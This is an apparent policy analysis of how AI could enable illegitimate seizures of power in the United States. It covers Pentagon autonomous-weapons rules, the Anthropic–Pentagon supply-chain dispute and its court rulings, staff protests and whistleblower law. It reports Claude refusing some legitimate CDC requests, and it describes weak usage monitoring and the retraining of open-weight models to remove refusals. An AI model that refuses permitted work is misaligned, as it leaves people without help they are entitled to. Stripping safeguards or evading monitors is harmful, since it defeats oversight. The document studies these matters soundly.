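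Outsiders have little chance of checking how the Pentagon applies its rules on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and duration. This would let legislators notice a run of waivers, but the public might never hear about them.

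Legal checks are also getting faster for some weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth told Pentagon lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which makes it harder to refuse. The order is very plausibly innocent, because these weapons protect troops from attacks already happening and the rules for using them stay the same. The same deadline for autonomous weapons that can attack people would be more worrying.

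### A new command for drones and robots

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build and supply drones and robots for the whole military. The military case is strong, because cheap drones have changed the war in Ukraine and the American services have developed theirs separately and slowly. As long as the new command mainly supplies equipment, officers elsewhere will still decide how to use it, so control will stay divided. The risk of a power grab would grow if one commander could also order the whole fleet into action.

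The law gives Congress some influence over the command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it alone but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

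A Pentagon memo of 30 November shows what might happen if Congress refuses the new powers. The project's leaders plan to discuss them with Congress by the end of December, propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command running by October. They say that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Delegating powers that the secretary already has is normal. But if Congress votes against a particular power and the secretary grants it anyway by delegation, the executive will have openly bypassed a limit Congress set on it.

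### Dependence on suppliers

The United States has recently moved to reduce the danger of relying on one AI supplier. In its memo, the White House tells military and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

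The same policy removes a possible check on the government. Agencies must make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against a supplier disabling a defence system during a war, and against a company's leaders paralysing the army to stage a coup. But if a supplier discovered that its model was helping the government seize power illegally, it could not stop the model without that government's approval.

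As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two of the president's advisers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon separately wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This demand led to a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Together, these rules could leave the government with eight suppliers whose systems all obey in the same way. Having many suppliers still protects against one company's secret loyalty, but it protects against an improper order only if some of the systems would refuse it.

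### Central control of AI development

A single national AI project would put the best researchers, chips and models in one organisation under government control. There is a serious security case for this, because one laboratory is easier to guard against Chinese spies than six. Companies would also stop racing each other and could spend longer on testing, and elected officials would have more say over a technology with military uses. The worry is that the project's leaders would have exclusive access to the technology, so no domestic rival could notice or match what they did. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and build in protections against a coup if they do centralise it.

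The United States did not have such a project in early December 2026. The Genesis Mission, which sounds like one, is an effort by the Department of Energy and science agencies to use AI in research. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies attended its first meeting with industry. Many of these companies compete with one another, and they still develop and sell their own models.

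Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that, despite its name, it is a committee and not a research laboratory. Trump did not say what powers it would have.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the White House's AI task force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study covers cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force also set up three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The members did not discuss new laws or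 rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Its most concrete work so far concerns a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. On 3 December members met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 an independent board committee at each company should meet to review whether the company is keeping to the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the auditors get enough access, these measures could make a plot inside a company harder to carry out, but they do not limit the government.

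In The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Clayton defends the force by saying that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. One office that hears about every serious incident could also respond faster than several agencies that each hear about a few. Critics mainly complain that the force is too weak. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The lack of authorisation also means that Congress has set no limits on the force, although it has granted no special powers either.

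So far the force is weak evidence that anyone is centralising power. Its leaders come from several agencies, it exists for 120 days, and it has no known authority to take over a company or its models. Its report is due in February 2027 and should cover civil liberties as well as security. But the report goes to Trump and his chief of staff, and warnings from the companies may go to the same small group of officials who can already review unreleased models in secret. Stronger evidence would be an order that extended the force and let it decide who may train or use the strongest models, or a decision to keep incident reports from Congress.

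The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force could affect selective enforcement. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI and before they bring charges. This helps prevent two offices from pursuing conflicting cases, but it would also make it easier for political appointees to stop a case against a friendly company or encourage one against a critic. A single decision would prove little, but outsiders could compare how the department treats similar conduct by companies that do and don't support the administration.

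The delays in the table are rough estimates for the United States.

| Sign | Where to look | Usual reporting delay | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies search merged databases for new purposes | Federal Register notices, contracts, court filings | Weeks to months | Detecting fraud |
| Officials use AI to find or punish critics | Court testimony, leaks, AI companies' reports on misuse | Months to years | Officials found the person in another way, or were investigating a real crime |
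| AI makes decisions that an official could have refused to make | Yearly inventories of AI use, staffing figures | Up to a year or more; military and intelligence uses may stay secret | Ordinary efforts to save time and money |
| Leaders remove overseers and don't replace them | Announcements, GAO reports | Days for a dismissal, months for an empty post | A new leader's normal changes of staff |
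| The military loosens its rules on autonomous weapons | New directives, notices to Congress | Days for a published directive; waivers may stay secret | A response to a real threat |
| Fewer people control more armed systems | Defence budgets, hearings, plans for new commands | Months to a year | Cheaper and safer ways to fight |
| The military depends on one AI supplier | Federal contract databases | About three months for Pentagon contracts | One product is much better than the others |
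| The government takes control of frontier AI development | Executive orders, budgets, legislation | Days for a public order; a classified project may stay secret for years | Protection against theft and accidents |

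## Limits on use set by AI companies and their staff

When a government buys AI from a private company, the company and its employees can object to how the government uses it. They can rule out some uses in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or watch for misuse. They can do this without a new law, and unlike most officials, they don't answer to the head of state. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, and the dispute that followed is the clearest test so far of how much such limits can achieve.

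### How a supplier can set limits and how a government can respond

A contract can forbid uses that are legal, which is helpful where the law is out of date. But a supplier can enforce the contract only if it finds out about a breach, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

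A model trained to refuse harmful requests can do so even if the supplier never learns of them, but it can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A model may also fail to recognise that a task is one step in a harmful plan, since matching two lists of names, for example, looks much the same whether the purpose is to find fraud or critics.

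A supplier that monitors use can notice patterns across many requests. Claude Gov, the version of Claude built for national security customers, had only weak monitoring. The monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Governments have good reason to resist closer monitoring, which would expose secret operations to the supplier's employees and any spies among them.

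A government that dislikes one AI company's limits can switch to another company, or download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so one company's limits may only delay a determined government.

The government can also put legal pressure on the supplier or try to compel it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders. It is unclear whether the president could use it to make a company supply a model without its usual limits, or retrain one to remove its refusals.

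### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the district court, the terms of use for government were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

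In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed bringing Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons. Better models could resolve his concern about weapons, which is mainly about engineering. But they would make the surveillance problem worse, so that concern is more political.

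On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and too important for it to do without.

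Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a much broader measure than switching supplier.

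The formal decision followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic later gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

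### OpenAI's replacement contract

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the extracts OpenAI published allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and defined the limits mostly by existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control.

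A limit of this kind adds little to the law, although OpenAI said it would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing even if those rules later changed. OpenAI relied more on technical protection. It would run the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keep its own safety systems in place, and involve staff with security clearance. If this works as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had.

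Users, journalists and some OpenAI staff criticised the agreement. On 2 March Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He announced new wording under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The revision made the limit on surveillance clearer, but the word "intentionally" could still allow the use of data about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

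In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his judgement deserves some caution. The Pentagon accepted some written limits from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own. This may be because OpenAI's terms left the government to decide what was lawful, or because officials objected more to Anthropic's public stance than to its limits. The two courts that heard Anthropic's case disagreed on much the same question.

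### How the two court rulings fit together

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one version of the label. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was reviewing the other version. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend that version, giving more weight to military needs during a conflict than to one company's financial losses.

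On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had announced the label before officials wrote down their reasons for it. Pentagon rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, the negotiator, had assessed it instead. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but she found the punishment that went beyond that choice unlawful.

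On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other version of the label by two votes to one. The court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. It also noted that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

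| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and a label under a law from 2010 | A label under a law from 2018 |
| Who can create a supply-chain risk under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier needs a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
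| Outcome | The measures were unlawful | The exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

The rulings do not conflict over what the two laws mean. The Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode, reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law is about what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

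The courts disagree about why the government acted, though both relied on timing. According to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals judges noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin relied on the fact that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But that statement both criticized the government and gave a final refusal of the contract term, so the dates can't show which provoked the response. The better evidence for retaliation is how far the first measures went, since Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic would have done nothing to make Claude safer for the Pentagon.

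Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and to stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. They don't allow it to forbid those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in unrelated business, and the appeals ruling doesn't exclude Claude from the rest of the government. In practice, it can be unclear which uses are banned. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting software if it runs on Claude, and expects some companies to avoid the question by dropping Anthropic entirely. The ban could therefore have some of the effect of forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

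In early December 2026, the full D.C. Circuit had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Anthropic requested the rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

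### What the appeals ruling means for built-in refusals

A model trained to refuse to help with a power grab would be most valuable in an army or police force. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon treat such training as a reason to exclude the supplier. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description.

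National Law Review warns that the same reading could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for a similar reason. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious interference. Otherwise, the government could label any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

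Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, argued that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could bring this label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to supply models that refuse less, though the ruling doesn't forbid refusals and the company can still sell models that have them to everyone else.

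A company that objects quietly may have little protection under either ruling. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism. But she left open whether a company's choice of limits is itself protected speech, as Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

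So far the label has not ruined Anthropic. The appeals court noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, but Lin's order had blocked the broadest measures for most of that time. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and over 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. A smaller company might have given in before a court could intervene.

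### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Citizens can vote out a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but citizens can't vote out Amodei. If his company decides which lawful operations the military may carry out, a private executive has taken over part of a decision that belongs to elected leaders. The appeals court's majority took this view, stating that in a republic the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

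The objection holds even if Anthropic's limits are wise, because another company's leaders might refuse to let the army defend an ally, or withdraw their model from a government whose policies they disliked. Anyone who supports giving executives a veto has to accept vetoes they disagree with as well. An executive who could stop an army's AI systems from working would also be well placed to stage a coup.

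Another objection is practical, since commanders have to know before an operation that their equipment will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the military depends on its product. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, officers might have had to wait for the company's answer during a crisis.

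These are strong reasons to prevent a supplier from interfering with a system the government already relies on, but much weaker reasons to stop it from stating its limits in advance, because the government can then buy from someone else. Anthropic had stated both limits from the start, and the Pentagon had worked under them for about two years. A refusal to sell becomes a veto only when no other supplier can do the job, so the risk of a veto depends on how concentrated the AI industry is. The government can reduce that risk by using several suppliers.

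Requiring that use be "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because in a power grab the people giving the orders would choose the lawyers who declared those orders lawful, and a court might rule too late. A supplier's limit on use would then be one of the few checks that did not depend on the executive branch. But such a situation would be rare, and a company might wrongly believe it was in one.

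Congress could best answer the democratic objection by writing the limits into law. Elected representatives would then decide what AI may do, every supplier would face the same rules, and no company would have to choose between its principles and a contract. Until then, a supplier's limits are easier to defend if they are few, public, stated before the sale and aimed at actions that would weaken democratic control. Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance fits that description well, but its limit on autonomous weapons fits less well because it was mainly a judgement about reliability, which the Pentagon could reasonably have tested for itself.

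### What staff did in the 2026 dispute

Nearly 900 people, most of them at Google and the rest at OpenAI, signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. Coup plotters exploit the same coordination problem, and the signatories tried to solve it by making everyone's position visible.

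It did not work, and OpenAI announced its agreement while people were still signing. Altman did publicly oppose the label on Anthropic, and OpenAI tightened its contract three days later, but customers and the press were also complaining by then. Staff may have contributed to the revision, but there is no good way to tell how much. The signatories were also a small minority. Fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 190,000 employees at Google's parent company signed.

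Thirty-eight employees of OpenAI and Google, by the district court's count, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and argued that punishing the company would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. The court cited the brief as evidence that the government's actions would discourage speech. But the government had not disputed that point, so Anthropic would very probably have won without the brief. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic lost.

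Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons without human authorisation, had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the contract. It had announced the revision five days before she resigned, so her resignation didn't cause the revision.

None of the three actions stopped the Pentagon from replacing Anthropic with suppliers that accepted its terms. They did show other employees, and later the courts, that people outside Anthropic were also concerned about the Pentagon's demands. People who sign a statement or resign in such a dispute are more likely to have that kind of effect than to get a contract cancelled.

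### Earlier staff campaigns

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone footage, as part of Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees, or nearly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

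This is the strongest example of staff pressure working, because Google gave up a contract it had expected to grow. But the contract was initially worth only about $9 million by some reports, so it was cheap to abandon, and Google was also facing bad publicity and criticism from academics. The result didn't last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

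In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The letter helped to bring him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

No other campaign described here succeeded as quickly or as completely. The letter probably mattered a great deal, and its threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to everyone who left. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and the board had never properly explained its decision. Many employees had money at stake too, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

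The OpenAI case also shows a danger of staff power, because employees used it to defeat the only body that could legally dismiss the chief executive. They may have been right, but an executive planning a power grab would benefit from the same loyalty. Staff influence therefore protects against power grabs only if employees are willing to use it against their own leaders.

**Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2025.** A group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid demanded that the company end all its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted company events, camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them. In August *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and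 in September it cut off the unit's access to some of its cloud storage and AI services.

Smith credited *The Guardian*'s reporting, which explains the timing better than the protests do, because the campaign had been running for more than a year. The staff may still have made the report harder to ignore. They did not get what they had asked for, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The unit had also reportedly moved its data elsewhere before the cut-off.

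Microsoft could act without reading its customer's files because its own business records supported parts of the report. It also only had to enforce an existing rule against using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, which is much easier for a company to justify than taking a new political position. This suggests that staff who want to prevent misuse should try to get clear limits into contracts and policies before they know of any breach.

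Four disputes are too few to support firm conclusions, and all four became famous. Campaigns that managers ignored are harder to find, so the true success rate is probably lower than this list suggests. None of these campaigns stopped a coup or a similar crisis, and a company that gave up a $9 million contract to calm its staff might behave very differently if its leaders stood to gain control of a state.

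### Whether staff and suppliers will keep this influence

Employees' strongest threat is to stop working, and it weakens as AI does more of the work. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers walk out. If people do all the research, the company loses about 30% of its output. If AI does 90% of the research and the researchers share the rest equally, the company loses 3%, which it could make up by running more copies of its models.

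Staff influence may not decline steadily as AI takes over their work. While AI can do most of a project but not all of it, the few people who do the rest become harder to replace. If only ten engineers understood how to train the next model, they could stop the project by refusing to work on it, and might have more influence than a thousand had before. But managers would know this too, and could choose those ten for their loyalty or automate their jobs next.

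Staff can also lose influence for ordinary reasons. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, a much harsher response than it had given to staff protests over Maven. By then technology companies had been cutting jobs for more than a year, so employees had less reason to think they were hard to replace.

Employees also have kinds of influence that don't depend on their labour. They can still embarrass a company in front of customers, advise legislators, or disclose wrongdoing, and some laws protect those who disclose it. But all of these require knowing what the company is doing, and fewer people know when a company has fewer employees.

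An AI supplier's influence over a government could grow as ministries and armies come to depend on AI, because the supplier's refusal to allow a use would cause more disruption. But the company's leaders will hold that influence, and if they no longer need their staff, they will have less reason to use it as their staff would wish.

Employees who expect their influence to shrink can use it now to get commitments that will be hard to reverse. They could ask their company to publish its limits on government use, make its government models refuse to help with power grabs just as its other models do, and let an outside body check both. Google's abandoned pledge shows that a promise is weak if the company can withdraw it alone. A clause requiring independent directors' approval or several months' public notice before any change would at least give people time to object.

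Staff can also coordinate with employees at rival companies before a dispute begins. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to decide and had a replacement within hours of the deadline, so staff at the other companies had almost no time to organise. If they had already agreed on a short list of uses they would all oppose, they could at least have told their leaders before OpenAI signed.

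## Whistleblowing by company and government insiders

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to stop it. Employees can openly protest a contract they know about, but a power grab would probably begin with something few people know about. Staff at an AI company can see who uses an unreleased model, which executives are exempt from logging and what the company kept from its auditors. Outsiders may learn these things months later, or never. Until independent inspectors can see the same records, whistleblowing is often the only way for outsiders to find out. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in The Indian Express, fairly object that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something is wrong inside an AI company.

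Suppose an engineer discovers that a senior executive can use the company's strongest model through an account that leaves no logs. The account might be left over from a test, or the executive might be using it to plan a confidential merger. Someone preparing a power grab would want the same access. The engineer can't tell which explanation is true. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and the access may not break any law, so the engineer may not be protected if they report it.

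### Making a disclosure

An engineer who may report a concern should first write down what they saw, when, and how they came to see it, and keep this separate from what they suspect. An investigator can check a specific claim, such as that an account made 400 requests in March and none of them appear in the log. The notes should also name the relevant systems and files, so that someone with legal powers can demand them later. Copying the files is riskier. American courts have sometimes protected employees who took documents to support a report, but taking model weights or customer data, or searching systems outside one's job, can lead to dismissal or prosecution. Employers can usually read anything on a work laptop, so the engineer should keep the notes elsewhere and leave company secrets out of them.

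The next step is to talk to an independent lawyer who specialises in whistleblowing, before telling anyone else. The company's lawyers represent the company, not the engineer. An independent lawyer can work out which state's law applies, whether a non-disclosure agreement is enforceable and how soon the engineer would have to file a claim for retaliation. Under some American laws, the deadline is 180 days. A federal law from 2016 lets people share trade secrets in confidence with a lawyer or an official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who doesn't suspect a violation should describe the problem without technical details until the lawyer has advised them. Nonprofits such as the Government Accountability Project also help whistleblowers.

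Reporting internally is the quickest way to rule out an innocent explanation, but it may alert the executive, who could then delete the evidence. The engineer can reduce that risk by reporting to a director or a head of security who doesn't answer to the executive.

A regulator can demand documents and investigate quietly, but it may not be able to do much with what it finds. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but they may protect a political ally.

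A journalist can make the matter public within days, even if the company and the regulator are both ignoring it. But whistleblowers usually have the least legal protection when they go to the press, and a published story can't be taken back. Someone who starts with a regulator can still go to a journalist later.

### When the information is classified

The engineer has fewer choices if the account is part of classified work for the government. Giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime under the Espionage Act of 1917, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. Even a lawyer can't hear the details without the right security clearance.

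Government employees normally take classified concerns to an inspector general. In the intelligence agencies, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass the concern on, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

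This procedure had a serious test in 2019, when an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed. The House impeached Trump that December. The Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he dismissed the inspector general two months later.

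The complaint reached Congress because one official insisted on it. The president can dismiss both that official and the director, so the procedure is weakest when the president is under suspicion. Trump's dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 weakened it further.

An official can also retaliate against a contractor's employee by telling the contractor to do it. The Senate has taken up a bill, S. 874, to protect whistleblowers from this kind of retaliation, according to the Congressional Record.

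### Which reports the law protects

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | People they protect | What those people can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and its general labour law | In force | Employees, but only a smaller "covered" group for catastrophic risks | Breaches of law; catastrophic risks | A manager, a colleague who can investigate, the Attorney General or a federal authority; any government agency for a breach of law |
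| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or a public body |
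| European Union's whistleblower directive | In force, and covers the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk. The engineer's discovery probably doesn't qualify, because the law covers only a few kinds of very large disaster. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a serious crime that a model carries out can count only if no person meaningfully oversees the model. LawAI notes that a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directed the model to carry it out, however large the attack. An executive who uses an obedient model to seize power would be directing it, so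 this part of the law doesn't cover the main danger. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The engineer may have better protection if the company has made a relevant promise, such as stating in its published framework that it logs all internal use of its models. The hidden account could then be evidence that the company isn't following its framework or has made a false statement about it. Either would break the law, and any employee can report a suspected breach. Staff who want this protection could press their company to state in its framework that nobody is exempt from logging.

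SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This would help the engineer, although LawAI warns that the company may be able to work out who made a report and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

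A covered employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which wouldn't deter a company with $500 million in revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more.

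Critics say that California's AI law leaves out most of the people who might notice a danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments excluded many job roles. The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press) calls this definition narrow and unprecedented.

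As a partial reply, LawAI points out that critical safety incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights, so a court might decide that everyone who works on information security is covered. Employees outside that group are still protected when they report breaches of the law. But contractors have neither protection, though companies often hire them to test models for dangers. An employee might also learn only in court whether they were covered. The company has to notify covered employees of their rights, so checking for a notice may help the engineer find out earlier.

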